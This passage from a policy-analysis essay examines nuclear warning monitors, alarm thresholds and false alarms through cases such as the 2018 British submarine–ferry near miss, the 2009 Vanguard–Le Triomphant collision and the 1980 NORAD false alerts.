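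American nuclear planners made nearly the opposite mistake with failed sensors. The appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) draws on the nuclear-command scholar Bruce Blair to describe how NORAD, the US-Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, interpreted unexplained outages. NORAD worried that saboteurs might have caused them, and took the threat seriously enough to treat an outage during a nuclear crisis as evidence of attack.

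Bayes' rule supports a weaker reaction to an outage. If an outage is twice as likely when an attack is coming as when none is, an estimated 20% chance of attack should rise to 33% after an outage. If ordinary faults cause nearly all outages, the estimate should barely change.

The case in the fourth row is the hardest to handle because nobody can test a monitor on events that have never happened. Software that must choose from a list of known labels will choose one even when none fits well. Designers can add an "unknown" label, but they must then decide how poor a match has to be before the software uses it. That cutoff is another alarm threshold, with the same trade-off.

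### Why a lower threshold is not a simple remedy

A normal report can rightly calm a crisis if the monitor is well calibrated, meaning that when it leaves a 5% chance of change, a change has happened about one time in twenty. In the example, such a report removes the apparent reason for A's leaders to strike first. Leaders who distrust every normal report in a crisis would lose that benefit and act on a fear that good evidence had already reduced.

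Lowering the alarm threshold makes normal reports more trustworthy but causes more false alarms. In the first table, moving the threshold from 2.33 to 1.64 cuts the miss rate from 20% to 6% and raises the chance of at least one false alarm in a 30-day crisis from 26% to 79%.

Those alarms would also come when people were most ready to believe them. With the threshold at 2.33, the chance that something has really changed is only 7% after an alarm in calm times, so officers have good reason to check before acting. In a crisis with a prior of 20%, the same alarm raises that chance to 95%. Lowering the threshold to 1.64 makes each alarm less convincing, but the chance after an alarm in that crisis is still 82%, far above the 10% at which A's leaders would be tempted to strike.

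Barrett and colleagues, following Blair, explain that during the Cold War NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. Under its warning procedures, positive signs from any two justified high confidence that an attack was under way. In a severe crisis, intelligence would already count as one of the two, so a single faulty sensor could be enough to produce high confidence in a false alarm.

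Minor alarms were common. From 1977 to 1983, American officers held between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year. These were the lowest level of formal meeting to assess a possible launch. At those rates, a 30-day crisis would include between 4 and 21 of them. Officers resolved nearly all of these alarms quickly, and no more than two a year led to a conference at the next level.

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used NORAD's data to estimate that a false alarm severe enough to trigger a nuclear attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. The estimate assumes that both superpowers would adopt a policy of launching on warning, before any warhead had landed, and it is better read as an argument against that policy than as a forecast. Barrett and colleagues, by contrast, found no applicable historical case of leaders facing a mistaken top-level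 warning during a US-Russian crisis, so their model allows the probability of a launch in response to be anything from zero to one.

Su and colleagues argue that states worried about missing a stealthy or very fast strike may bring AI into their nuclear systems more quickly, including AI they have not tested enough. A government that did this could end up with more false alarms and an unknown miss rate.

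The consequences of a false alarm depend on how people respond. A sonar operator can investigate a doubtful contact by listening for longer or asking for a change of course, so a low alarm threshold on board makes sense as long as the crew can keep up with the alarms. Headquarters can easily check a doubtful warning against a second sensor. A much higher threshold is appropriate for any step that an adversary would notice, such as sending more submarines to sea, because the other side may mistake a precaution for preparation to attack.

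## The 2018 near miss between a British submarine and a ferry

On 6 November 2018, the sonar team on a submerged British submarine correctly warned that an approaching ferry might hit them. The commanding officer cancelled the avoidance procedure because the tactical display showed the ferry passing about 1,000 yards (910 metres) away, but it passed at about 250 yards (230 metres). The case is useful because outsiders can follow, almost minute by minute, how a computed display reassured a crew in danger.

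The Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) investigates accidents at sea for the British government. Its *Report on the investigation of the near miss between the ro-ro ferry* (2020) draws on the ferry's voyage recorder and the navy's analysis of both vessels' positions. The navy did not disclose the submarine's speed, so MAIB assumed 6 knots in its calculations.

### Thirteen minutes in the North Channel

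The submarine had left Faslane, its base in Scotland, two days earlier for eight days of safety training. It had recently been in maintenance and had many new crew members. Trainers were on board, led by an officer qualified to command a submarine. The officer of the watch was doing that job at sea for the first time.

After the submarine dived that morning, the commanding officer had ordered it to stay south of the ferry routes between Belfast and Cairnryan in Scotland. It was also to stay at periscope depth, where the afternoon's training would start. A submarine at that depth is shallow enough for a ship to hit. The ferry, Stena Superfast VII, had left Belfast at 11:30 with 282 people on board and was travelling at 21 knots. There was a gale, but visibility was good.

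At 12:43, a trainee at the periscope saw a ship and estimated its range at 9,000 to 10,000 yards. The team identified it as a ferry, matched it to a sonar contact and entered it in the command system, which plots nearby traffic.

By about 12:47 the estimated range had fallen to 6,000 yards, and the ferry was coming almost straight at the submarine. The navigating officer took over the periscope from the trainee. The officer of the watch asked the commanding officer to come to the control room and turned the submarine to port to get clear of the ferry's path, but the turn was towards the ferry.

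The sonar operators then noticed that the ferry's bearing was not changing. A ship that gets closer on a steady bearing is on course to collide, whatever its range. They started a close quarters procedure, a drill in which the whole control room concentrates on one contact and, if a collision threatens, takes the submarine beneath it. When the commanding officer arrived, the officer of the watch told him of a plan to dive if the ferry came within 2,500 yards.

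At 12:54:50 the ferry's lookout saw a periscope close on the port bow. The ferry's officer of the watch judged from the periscope's wake that the submarine was crossing ahead, and at 12:55:20 began turning to port. The submarine's commanding officer saw the turn. According to the display, the ferry was about 2,000 yards away and would pass about 1,000 yards away. He cancelled the procedure and ordered the boat to stay at periscope depth.

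By 12:56:03 the periscope was passing close along the ferry's starboard side. The navy later put the closest distance at 250 to 500 yards, while the ferry's master had reported 50 to 100 metres. MAIB concluded that there would have been a serious risk of collision if the ferry had not turned.

### The timing and the go-deep range

The submarine's team wrongly believed that the ferry was travelling at 15 knots. A knot is about 2,000 yards an hour, so the error greatly changed how much time they thought they had to avoid it.

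| Case | Closing speed | Time to close 6,000 yards |
|---|---|---|
| Ferry at 15 knots, as the team believed | 15 knots | 12 min |
| Ferry at 21 knots, its real speed | 21 knots | 8 min 34 s |
| Submarine also heads towards the ferry at 6 knots | 27 knots | 6 min 40 s |
| Submarine heads away from the ferry at 6 knots | 15 knots | 12 min |

The first two rows don't account for the submarine's movement. MAIB gives the figures only as estimates because the submarine was crossing the ferry's path. The closest approach came about nine minutes after the turn.

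A submarine takes about a minute to get from periscope depth to a depth at which it can pass under any merchant ship. In that minute, the distance between two vessels approaching head-on at a combined 27 knots shrinks by 900 yards. The crew must start the dive before the ferry is within that distance, which submariners call the go-deep range. If the ferry is travelling at 15 knots, the same calculation gives a go-deep range of only 700 yards.

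MAIB does not give the ferry's true range at 12:47, but the times allow a rough estimate. At 21 knots the ferry covered about 6,300 yards between then and the closest approach, so the estimate of 6,000 was probably close. By 12:55, a ferry making 15 knots would have been about 2,000 yards away, which matches the display when the commanding officer cancelled the procedure, while one making 21 knots would have been about 400 yards away. The navy's analysis implies a slightly larger distance than 400 yards. It puts the ferry 800 to 1,000 yards from the periscope when the lookout saw it, and so roughly 450 to 650 yards away when it began to turn.

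By this estimate, the gap between the ferry's displayed and actual positions grew by about 200 yards a minute. A series of slight overestimates of the range would have been enough to cause this, and each would have looked consistent with the one before.

The reconstruction also suggests that the plan to dive at 2,500 yards was sound. When the display reached that figure, the true range was probably between 1,100 and 1,600 yards, still outside the go-deep range. But the boat stayed shallow after the display passed 2,500 yards. By the time the commanding officer cancelled the procedure, the ferry was less than a minute away, and it may already have been too late to dive safely. The more serious failure was probably the failure to dive a minute or two earlier, when even the incorrect display gave a reason to do so.

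### A person's estimate on a computer's display

A person got the range wrong. The periscope watchkeeper can judge distance by eye or use a rangefinder, which measures the angle between the top and bottom of a ship and converts it to a distance using the ship's height. A ship 40 metres high at a distance of 1,000 metres fills an angle of 2.3 degrees, but if the watchkeeper assumes it is 50 metres high, the same angle gives a distance of 1,250 metres.

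The command system used the watchkeeper's ranges and bearings to show the ferry on a north-easterly course at 15 knots. The system could also estimate a range from sonar bearings alone, but its designers had programmed it to rank periscope information above sonar. This is a sensible general rule, because the sonar estimate is right only if the other ship holds its course, while the watchkeeper can at least see the ship. But the rule ranks sensors by type, regardless of how good a particular reading is. MAIB does not publish the range that sonar alone would have given, so it is impossible to say whether the opposite rule would have done better that day.

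MAIB's main explanation for the error is that nobody properly supervised the watchkeeper. Nothing malfunctioned, and a paper plot using the same ranges would also have misled the crew, so it would be unfair to call this a failure of automation.

But the display made the error harder to see. Someone who hears an officer call out "about 2,000 yards" knows it is an estimate, but the display showed that estimate as a ship with a definite course, speed and passing distance. If the system had shown a range of possible positions, or marked the track as based only on the periscope, the commanding officer would have had a reason to ask for another measurement. Experiments, including laboratory studies of submarine tracking, can test whether operators use such cues.

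### The evidence against the display

Several things in the control room pointed to a closer ferry or could have revealed one:

- The bearing was steady, and the sonar team had raised the alarm because of it.
- The sound of the ferry gave a rough indication of how near it was.
- A monitor in the control room showed live video from the periscope, and the ferry's closeness was visible on it.
- The submarine had a radar, which would have measured the range directly. Nobody switched it on. Navy guidance recommended radar near fishing boats but gave no specific direction for merchant ships.
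- The first two range estimates were 3,000 to 4,000 yards apart and about four minutes apart in time. Even after subtracting the submarine's own 6 knots, that implies a ferry making at least 16 knots, and possibly 24.

A brief radio signal from the ferry seemed to support the display. Ships broadcast their identity, position and speed through the automatic identification system (AIS), and the submarine picked up the ferry's signal when the display showed the ferry about 3,300 yards away. MAIB says this information correlated with the track but does not say how closely the positions agreed. A steady signal would have shown the ferry's real speed, but a low periscope receives AIS badly in rough seas.

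The crew also misread the ferry's left turn, which it made to avoid the submarine. They had noticed that the ferry was to the right of its usual track and expected it to turn left to get back, so they took the turn as confirmation that they had understood the situation. The ferry had already been on a course to rejoin its planned route since 12:47.

The senior trainer was in the control room throughout and did not intervene, because he agreed with the commanding officer's assessment. MAIB thinks his silence probably reassured the crew. His silence was a normal report, as defined earlier, but a weak one. None of the three officers whom MAIB describes as more experienced checked the range through the periscope. They were all relying on the navigating officer's estimate, so their agreement added little.

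There was also some pressure to stay shallow, because diving would have meant coming straight back up for the afternoon's training. MAIB thinks this may have influenced the decision.

### No report ashore

Once the ferry was moving away, the submarine's team went back to its routine and prepared for the afternoon's training. It did not report the event ashore, since the display had shown the ferry passing at a safe distance.

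The submarine stayed silent because its crew thought all was well, but the ferry's master reported the near miss to his company and the coastguard. MAIB learned of it at 11:39 the next morning, nearly 23 hours later, and told navy headquarters. The admiral in charge of submarine operations then ordered the submarine back to Faslane for an investigation and more simulator training.

Stena also played the event down at first. Its spokesman said the ferry and the people on it had never been in danger, according to the BBC's *Royal Navy nuclear submarine's near miss with ferry* (2019), but MAIB found that they had been in immediate danger.

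### Karen and HMS Ambush

The MAIB compared the near miss with two collisions in the preceding three and a half years. In April 2015 a submarine travelling deep through the Irish Sea caught the nets of the trawler Karen and dragged her backwards at about 7 knots. Her stern went under before a cable snapped and freed her. Nobody was hurt.

According to MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the collision between the stern trawler Karen* (2016), the submarine's team had classified Karen as a small merchant ship, mainly because sonar had not picked up trawling noise. A submarine at that depth can pass safely under a merchant ship, but not through the nets behind a trawler. The team had made the same mistake about most of the vessels nearby. The commanding officer had also decided there were too many contacts to run a close quarters procedure for each, which is a drawback of a low alarm threshold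 in busy water.

The submarine's hull vibration monitor and one of its sonars picked up an unusual noise from the collision. The command team discussed it briefly and decided that the boat had lost one of the sound-absorbing tiles on its hull. Nearly three hours later, a message arrived from headquarters describing the accident and stating that the submarine was assumed not to be involved. The commanding officer only then realised that the submarine had been involved.

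In July 2016 HMS Ambush, an attack submarine, hit a merchant ship, Andreas, off Gibraltar while training future captains. The students were raising the periscope only occasionally, to practise avoiding detection, and were watching a yacht. The team assumed the position of Andreas from out-of-date AIS data. According to Forces News' *Royal Navy Sub Commander Who 'Took Eye Off Ball' Sentenced*, the court martial heard that the instructor had a second periscope but relied on the students' images instead of making his own observations. Repairs cost £2.1 million and took three months.

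Of the three cases, the Ambush collision is the clearest warning about displays, because a position can stay on a screen after it has stopped being accurate. The Karen accident was mainly a classification error. In all three cases, though, the crew did not realise in time to act that its picture of nearby vessels was wrong.

No one knows how often such errors happen. These three became public because other vessels were involved. A submarine that badly misjudged a ship's range and passed it unseen would leave no public record, and its crew might never learn of the error.

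### How much applies to a missile submarine

The Ministry of Defence would not say which of its ten submarines was involved in the ferry incident. Only four of the ten carried nuclear missiles. Edwards (2021), in *Royal Navy silent on nuclear submarine crashes*, notes that the press suggested it was one of those four, possibly HMS Vengeance, but the navy declined to confirm this.

The near miss happened during a training exercise with a partly new crew, in one of the busiest stretches of water around Britain. A missile submarine on patrol has a fully trained crew and spends most of its time deep and away from ferry routes. Similar dangers are more likely when boats pass through coastal waters on their way to and from Faslane. An adversary, unlike the ferry, would be trying to hide and would not turn away at the last moment to prevent an accident.

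The incident most closely parallels nuclear command in how one estimate spread. Suppose an analyst judges a foreign exercise to be routine, an official enters "routine" in a status system, and five others read the entry and agree. A leader may then believe that six people have assessed the exercise, when only one has. The ferry case does not prove that governments make this mistake, and they usually have more time and more sources than a control room. A leader can guard against the mistake by asking which of the six saw the original evidence.

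The navy's remedies apply only partly to deterrent patrols. It changed its training so that crews complete a close quarters procedure once someone has started it, which would help on any submarine. It also recommended using radar near shipping lanes when operations permit, but deterrent patrols usually would not permit this because a radar transmission can reveal the boat's position.

MAIB recommended an independent review of whether the changes had worked. The ministry accepted the recommendation and said the Defence Maritime Regulator would lead it, according to a parliamentary answer carried by Parallel Parliament. When Edwards asked in 2021 whether the review had taken place, the navy would not say.

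### The depth gauge and the value of a second instrument

A failure disclosed in November 2023 certainly involved a missile submarine. According to the BBC's *Nuclear-armed submarine suffered malfunction*, a defence source confirmed that the main depth gauge on a Vanguard-class boat had failed while it was diving, but that a secondary gauge was still working. The failure happened more than a year before it was disclosed, as the boat prepared to go on patrol.

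Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2023) records that James Cartlidge, the procurement minister, declined to discuss the incident in the Commons. Two days later James Heappey, the armed forces minister, said the wider safeguards appeared to have worked, in that "a second gauge was able to avert what was reported ...", according to the Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He did not say how deep the boat went, who noticed or how the first gauge failed, so Breaking Defense's *Second depth gauge saved UK Vanguard nuclear sub diving dangerously low* attributes more to him than he confirmed.

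The dramatic details come from The Sun, which relied on an unnamed source. In its account, the control room crew thought the boat was level when it was still descending. Engineers, who were not responsible for depth, noticed the descent and raised the alarm. The Maritime Executive's *Royal Navy Nuclear Missile Sub Accidentally Dove to Danger Zone* (2023) relays that they saw it on a separate gauge of their own. The Sun's source also said that the boat was still at a depth where it could operate (Patrick, 2023, *Royal Navy nuclear submarine ‘sinks to dangerous depths after gauge malfunctions’*), so the headlines probably overstate how close it came to disaster.

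Depth gauge failures are uncommon but do happen. In Forces News' *Navy faces tough test finding out what caused reported gauge failure*, former submarine captain Ryan Ramsey recalled seeing two in 23 years.

A second instrument helps most when it does not share the first one's faults. Suppose a gauge fails unnoticed on one patrol in 1,000. If two such gauges fail independently, both will fail on one patrol in a million. But if a tenth of failures have a shared cause, such as a blocked pipe or a faulty power supply, both will fail on about one patrol in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

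Someone also has to compare the two readings. If The Sun's account is right, the boat depended on engineers noticing something outside their job. Software could compare the gauges continuously and sound an alarm when they disagree, which is a good use of automation because people might miss the disagreement. The crew would not know at first which gauge was wrong, but they could stop the descent while they found out.

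The ferry's range was harder to check than a submarine's depth. A missile submarine can use a second depth gauge throughout a patrol because the gauge makes no noise and sends no signal. The best independent check on the ferry's range was radar, which a submarine trying to stay hidden has good reason to leave switched off.

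## The 2009 collision of HMS Vanguard and Le Triomphant

On the night of 3–4 February 2009, the British missile submarine HMS Vanguard and the French missile submarine Le Triomphant collided underwater in the Atlantic with about 250 people aboard in total. Nobody was hurt, and both governments said the reactors and weapons were safe. As far as outsiders can tell, neither crew knew that another submarine was there, whereas in the ferry incident the crew's display showed the other vessel in the wrong place.

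### Ten days with the wrong explanation

Le Triomphant was near the end of a 70-day patrol. After the impact her commander surfaced and reported that he had hit something, probably a shipping container, and was heading back to Brest. Hervé Morin, then the French defence minister, gave this account on television, according to AFP's *Nuclear subs didn't know they'd hit each other* (2009). The French told the British about the impact and learned that Vanguard had also had a problem. A British team inspected Le Triomphant and concluded that the two submarines had hit each other.

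According to Shine's *Collision of silent subs to get countries talking*, Morin said the navies could exchange information only after Vanguard was back at base. Vanguard reached Faslane on 14 February, so the French theory that Le Triomphant had hit a container probably lasted about ten days. The French commander's guess was reasonable, since a container was a familiar cause that fitted what he had felt. A British crew made a similar mistake in 2015, when it took the snagging of a trawler's nets for a lost hull tile.

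On 6 February, the French defence ministry announced that Le Triomphant had struck a "submerged object", as the French deputy Olivier-Coupeau (2009) recalled in *Question écrite n° 42520*. Both countries confirmed the collision on 16 February. Olivier-Coupeau and AFP credit the British press with revealing it, but Milmo (2009), in *So, Admiral, what have you got to say about the nuclear submarine*, writes that a French navy statement forced Britain to acknowledge it. When the attack submarine HMS Ambush hit a merchant ship in 2016, the Ministry of Defence issued its *Royal Navy statement* (2016) the same day. But the merchant crew had seen that collision, and Ambush was not on a deterrent patrol.

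The position, depth and courses of the two boats in 2009 remain secret, as do their sonar recordings and the findings of any inquiry. Admiral Jonathon Band, the head of the Royal Navy, said only that the boats had touched at very low speed. Daniel Garrun of Naval Technology quotes a ministry spokesman who said Vanguard had "only scrapes", but Milmo's witnesses also saw dents. Le Triomphant lost the sonar dome on her bow and faced up to four months of repairs. The National Interest's *Commander! We Hit a Missile Submarine* reports a Royal Navy whistleblower's later claim that poor British communication, equipment and seamanship were to blame, but no public evidence supports it.

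### Why neither crew heard the other

Passive sonar cannot pick up a boat that is quiet enough. A British spokesman told Garrun's publication that the two boats' anti-sonar measures may have been "too effective".

A comparison by Pierre Vandier, then head of the French navy, gives a rough idea of how close two missile submarines might have to be to hear each other. He told a parliamentary committee that the area of the Atlantic in which such a submarine can be heard is like a tennis ball in a building complex of 124,000 square metres, and he put the Atlantic at 106 million square kilometres (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 32*, 2023). Taken literally, the comparison implies a detection range of 1 to 2 km, depending on whether he meant the ball's cross-section or its whole surface. It was a figure of speech, and real ranges vary with the water, but two boats closing at 7 km/h would cover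 that distance in 9 to 17 minutes, and passive sonar would at first give only a bearing.

There is no evidence that software discarded a faint contact or labelled it wrongly, so the case is of little use for studying automation bias. It does illustrate that a search may find nothing because it cannot detect what is there, rather than because the water is empty.

A French operations centre sends each missile submarine what it knows about allied and hostile ships, aircraft and submarines that could detect it, so that the commander can keep well away. The centre could not warn Le Triomphant about Vanguard because it did not know Vanguard's position.

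### What a patrol planner looks for

French admirals have explained patrol planning in more detail than most. Bernard-Antoine Morio de l'Isle, then commander of the French submarine force, described it in a hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 40* (2019).

The submarine must stay where its missiles can reach their targets, so longer-range missiles give it more ocean to hide in. Within that area, the commander looks for layers of warm and cold water that bend sound away from listeners. Morio de l'Isle gave the example of a frigate in the Mediterranean. In winter, when the water is the same temperature from top to bottom, the frigate can detect targets up to 150 km away. In September, with warm water on top, its direct detection range falls to a few kilometres. A submarine also needs detailed seabed charts and benefits from avoiding shipping lanes, fishing grounds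 and anti-submarine patrols.

Morio de l'Isle said that in three days a submarine can be anywhere in an area the size of France. That is about 550,000 square kilometres, equal to a circle with a radius of 420 km. A submarine could travel from the centre to the edge in that time at less than 6 km/h.

People and machinery limit when submarines can sail. French patrols last about 70 days, and the base at Île Longue, near Brest, takes about seven weeks to prepare a boat, which is then available for roughly five months. One boat is on patrol, a second can sail at very short notice, a third is in routine maintenance, and the fourth is usually in a two-year overhaul.

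The French commander has complete freedom over the boat's route. Headquarters does not know where the boat is and reviews the patrol only after the boat returns. This secrecy protects the boat if information leaks from headquarters, but it also means nobody ashore can warn the commander that an allied submarine is nearby.

### Waterspace management and its exception

Navies normally keep their own and allied submarines apart through waterspace management. An authority ashore assigns each boat a fixed area, a band of depths, or a box of water that moves along its planned track, and keeps other friendly submarines out of it. In wartime this also prevents attacks on friendly boats, because a captain who detects a submarine in a reserved area can tell whether it might be on the same side.

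French naval staff told AFP that France already coordinated the patrol zones of its attack submarines with allies but never exchanged information about its missile submarines. NATO's spokesman said the alliance had no role in managing any member's missile submarine movements. Milmo reported that allies routinely share submarine deployments and that France was understood to take part. This seems to conflict with these statements, but it would be correct if it referred to attack submarines.

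Allies do not share the patrol zones of their missile submarines because doing so would make the boats easier to find. If a boat could be anywhere in 1,000,000 square kilometres and its government tells an ally which tenth it is in, anyone who obtains the message has only 100,000 square kilometres to search. NATO headquarters, where officers and diplomats from dozens of countries work, also had a reputation for leaks, according to AFP.

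Two navies could reveal less by agreeing in advance on separate depth bands. Each boat could then use the whole area, and a leak would reveal its depth band but not its location. The arrangement would be imperfect, since boats change depth to receive messages and to use the sound layers, but it might have prevented this collision.

Naval commanders knew of the risk of collision long before 2009. Admiral Sandy Woodward, who commanded Britain's submarines in 1984, recalled that his French counterpart had proposed sharing information on missile-submarine patrols to avoid such an accident. They reached no agreement.

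### What the two countries have agreed since

After the collision, Morin suggested that the two countries could "think about the patrol zones". Hans Kristensen said the accident showed the allies needed to talk more, according to Ploughshares' *Nuclear submarines unexpectedly collide*. In March 2010 the Guardian reported that France had offered to share patrols, so that one country's submarine could sometimes stand in for the other's. Farley's *Joint UK-France SSBN Fleet?* quotes the report as saying Britain opposed this as politically unacceptable. Later that year, Morin denied that submarine patrols were under discussion, according to Bruxelles2's *What are the French and British really discussing?*.

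Sharing patrols is a much bigger step than keeping two boats apart. Admiral Bernard Rogel, then head of the French navy, said in 2014 that joint patrols would require the two countries to define common vital interests and to be sure that each would act for the other (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 43*), neither of which is needed to avoid collisions.

In 2019, Morio de l'Isle described close and regular tactical exchanges with the British, including joint training. In the Northwood Declaration of July 2025, Britain and France said their nuclear forces were independent but could be coordinated, and they set up a steering group. No agreement on patrol areas is publicly known, but the two navies would have good reason to make one in secret and may have done so.

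### Same aims, same water

A BBC correspondent called the collision a "one-in-a-million chance". Lewis (2009) doubted this in *When SSBNs Collide*, though he had no better explanation. A short calculation suggests he was right to doubt it.

Suppose two submarines move about at random in the same area. Seen from one of them, the other sweeps out a long strip of water, and they meet if the first is in the strip. The expected number of encounters is:

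width × relative speed × time ÷ area

If the strip is 0.1 km wide and the relative speed is 7 km/h, the strip covers 1,176 square kilometres over a 70-day patrol (1,680 hours). In an area of 1,000,000 square kilometres, the expected number of encounters per patrol is about 0.0012, or one in every 850 patrols. In an area of 10,000 square kilometres, it is about 0.12.

An encounter here only means that one boat passes over, under or into the other. If each hull is 12 metres high and each boat chooses its depth at random within a 300-metre band, the hulls will overlap in depth about 8% of the time. That lowers the chance of a collision to about 1 in 11,000 in the larger area and 1 in 110 in the smaller one. The reduction would be smaller in practice, since both crews may prefer the same depth for the same reasons.

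For the whole Atlantic, the same calculation gives about one in 1.1 million per patrol. The correspondent's figure is about right for two boats that might be anywhere in that ocean on a single patrol. But by 2009 Britain and France had each kept at least one missile submarine at sea for 37 years, or about 190 periods of 70 days. Over that time, the chance of a collision would be about 1 in 56 if the boats had shared an area of 1,000,000 square kilometres. If they had always shared the same 10,000 square kilometres, the expected number of collisions would be nearly two. One collision is not enough to measure how far the patrol areas overlapped, but it is much less surprising if the navies often patrolled the same areas.

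They had reasons to do so, since both wanted deep, quiet water away from traffic, within missile range and not too far from home. Milmo describes missile submarines as drawn to the same "nesting grounds". The next table divides 1,000,000 square kilometres into 100 equal areas, one of which is the best hiding place.

| How each boat spends its patrol | Chance that both are in the same area at a given time | Expected encounters in 70 days, ignoring depth |
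|---|---|---|
| Equal time in every area | 1% | 0.12% |
| Half its time in the best area, the rest spread evenly | 25% | 3% |
| All its time in the best area | 100% | 12% |

Two navies can choose the same patrol area without communicating, and planning software could make this more likely. If they give similar programs similar ocean data and ask for the safest water, they are likely to get similar answers, which an adversary with the same data could also work out. It is not publicly known whether the British or French navy used such software in 2009.

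### Randomised patrols

Navies can use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to make patrols less predictable. Suppose a submarine can hide in one of three areas and an adversary can search only one. If the adversary searches the right area, it has a 10% chance of finding the submarine in the quietest area and a 20% chance in either of the others.

A planner who always chooses the quietest area runs a 10% risk once the adversary has learned the habit. Choosing that area half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time cuts the risk to 5%. The adversary then has the same chance of success wherever it looks, since half of 10% and a quarter of 20% are both 5%.

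If an ally uses the same method independently, the two boats choose the same area 37.5% of the time rather than every time. Random choice makes collisions less likely, but only coordination can rule them out.

Police at Los Angeles airport began using software based on this kind of game in 2007 to schedule checkpoints, and the US Coast Guard later used it for patrols in Boston harbour. No navy has said it plans missile-submarine patrols this way. The French commander's freedom of movement makes patrols somewhat unpredictable, but people tend to be bad at acting randomly, and commanders who trained together may have similar habits.

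Regular sailings also help a rival tell routine from preparation for war. Suppose a rival puts the chance of such preparation at 1% in a given week. If an unscheduled sailing happens in 2% of ordinary weeks and 50% of weeks with preparations, seeing one should raise the rival's estimate to 20%. If departures are so irregular that a surprising one happens in 30% of ordinary weeks, seeing one should raise the estimate only to 1.7%. Irregular sailings therefore cause less alarm, but they also make it harder for a rival to notice a real change or to be reassured when there is none.

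A navy can get much of both benefits by keeping its departures regular, since observers can see them, and choosing its patrol areas at random. French departures are already fairly regular. The submarine commanders told parliament that France had completed 471 patrols by April 2014 and 504 by June 2019, an average of one every 57 days. But regular departures let an adversary know roughly when to wait outside the port. Morio de l'Isle called departure a phase of great vulnerability, and France uses minehunters, frigates and aircraft to protect departing submarines.

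### Extra sailings as signals

France broke its usual pattern after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The War Zone's *France Has Increased Its Ballistic Missile Submarine Patrols For The First Time*, drawing on a local newspaper, reported that two more missile submarines had left Île Longue to join the one already on patrol, and interpreted the move as a signal to Russia. Overt Defense's *France Increases Nuclear Force Readiness Amid War In Ukraine* (2022) said France was probably moving the boats out of a base that Russia might attack. A government could intend both, and an outside observer cannot tell which matters more.

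The French navy's magazine, Cols Bleus (2022), did not indicate the change. On 29 March 2022, it printed a standard line giving the average number of missile submarines on patrol as one. This line would have looked the same whatever was happening. It was accurate as a long-run average, but a reader who took it as a description of that week could have been wrong by two submarines.

At the 2023 hearing in the Assemblée nationale, a deputy from the governing party praised the build-up, saying it had been clearly visible at Brest and that this, too, was deterrence. In 2014 Rogel had warned the Assemblée nationale that if France did not keep a boat at sea continuously, an unplanned sailing during a crisis could be taken as a strategic signal, confuse the political message and tempt an adversary to try to disable the force. In 2022 France already had a boat at sea, so an attack on the others could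 not have disarmed the country, and the extra sailings were much less risky than the ones Rogel had in mind. How Moscow interpreted them is not publicly known.

A leader can also send a signal without visibly moving a submarine. In August 2025, after threatening remarks by the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev, Donald Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "appropriate regions". He did not say whether they carried nuclear missiles or were only nuclear-powered, and outsiders could not check that they had moved.

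### A collision or loss during a crisis

In February 2009 neither government had reason to suspect an attack, but a commander in a crisis might interpret the same impact differently. Rogel was commanding a missile submarine on patrol on 11 September 2001, and one of the first messages he received said, in substance, that 5,000 people were dead and the United States had declared itself at war. He told his crew nothing for 30 days. If something had struck his boat an hour after that message, he might not have first assumed it was a container.

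Headquarters expects silence from a boat on patrol, so even a complete loss could go unnoticed. If a boat sank without releasing a distress buoy, and no underwater microphone picked up the sound, headquarters might not know until the boat failed to return. If the loss were equally likely on any day, the average delay before headquarters knew would be 35 days for a 70-day patrol and more than 100 days for a patrol as long as Vengeance's in 2026.

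A government that learned it had lost a submarine might well suspect a rival. After the Russian submarine Kursk sank in August 2000, senior Russian officials blamed a collision with a Western submarine. The official investigation found that a torpedo had exploded on board. The Kursk sank in peacetime and in shallow water, where investigators could inspect the wreck. If a missile submarine sank in the deep Atlantic during a crisis, investigators might be unable to establish the cause within the days the crisis lasted.

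An earlier false explanation can make a later true one harder to believe. Olivier-Coupeau asked whether the trawler Bugaled Breizh, lost off Cornwall in January 2004, might also have been hit by a submarine, since the government had been wrong about Le Triomphant. The official reply pointed to a fishing accident. Lickley (2021), in *Bugaled Breizh Inquests Summing up and Determinations of Judge Lickley QC*, recounts that the trawler sank within minutes and all five crew drowned. His inquest also found that it was a fishing accident, more than 17 years after the sinking.

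Even a minor collision could worsen a crisis if it forced the only boat on patrol to go home. Its government would have to send out a replacement early. A rival that saw the unexpected return and departure, but didn't know about the accident, might conclude that the other side was raising its alert. The government could explain the accident, but it would then be admitting that its second-strike force was temporarily weaker. If a second boat were already at sea, the government could bring the damaged one home without hurrying another out.

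## The American false missile alerts of June 1980

On 3 and 6 June 1980, displays at American command posts falsely showed Soviet missiles heading for the United States. A faulty chip had altered a routine message that NORAD, the US-Canadian warning command, sent to confirm that its communication lines were working. Bomber crews started their engines on both days, but officers dismissed the warnings because satellites and radars had detected no missiles.

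### A message to prove the line was working

NORAD's computers, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, analysed data from warning satellites and radars. They sent the results to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre in Maryland.

NORAD transmitted constantly, because a line that carried only attack warnings would be silent almost all the time and nobody would notice if it broke. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the usual message was a filler in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. As long as it kept arriving, the command posts knew that the line worked.

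The satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent their data directly to the other three posts as well as to NORAD. Data from the other sensors, including the main radars for land-based missiles, reached the three posts only after NORAD had processed it.

### Three false readings in ten days

The first false reading came on 28 May and lasted six seconds at SAC. Officers recognised it as an anomaly and did nothing, though NORAD began a technical investigation. Most of the figures below come from *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), a memo Defense Secretary Harold Brown sent to President Carter on 7 June.

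| Date | SAC | Pentagon | Alternate centre | NORAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 | None | 9,000 | None |
| 3 June | 2, then 200, later 2,020 | 200, then apparently 220 | None | None |
| 6 June | 2,000 | 6 | 2,020 | None |

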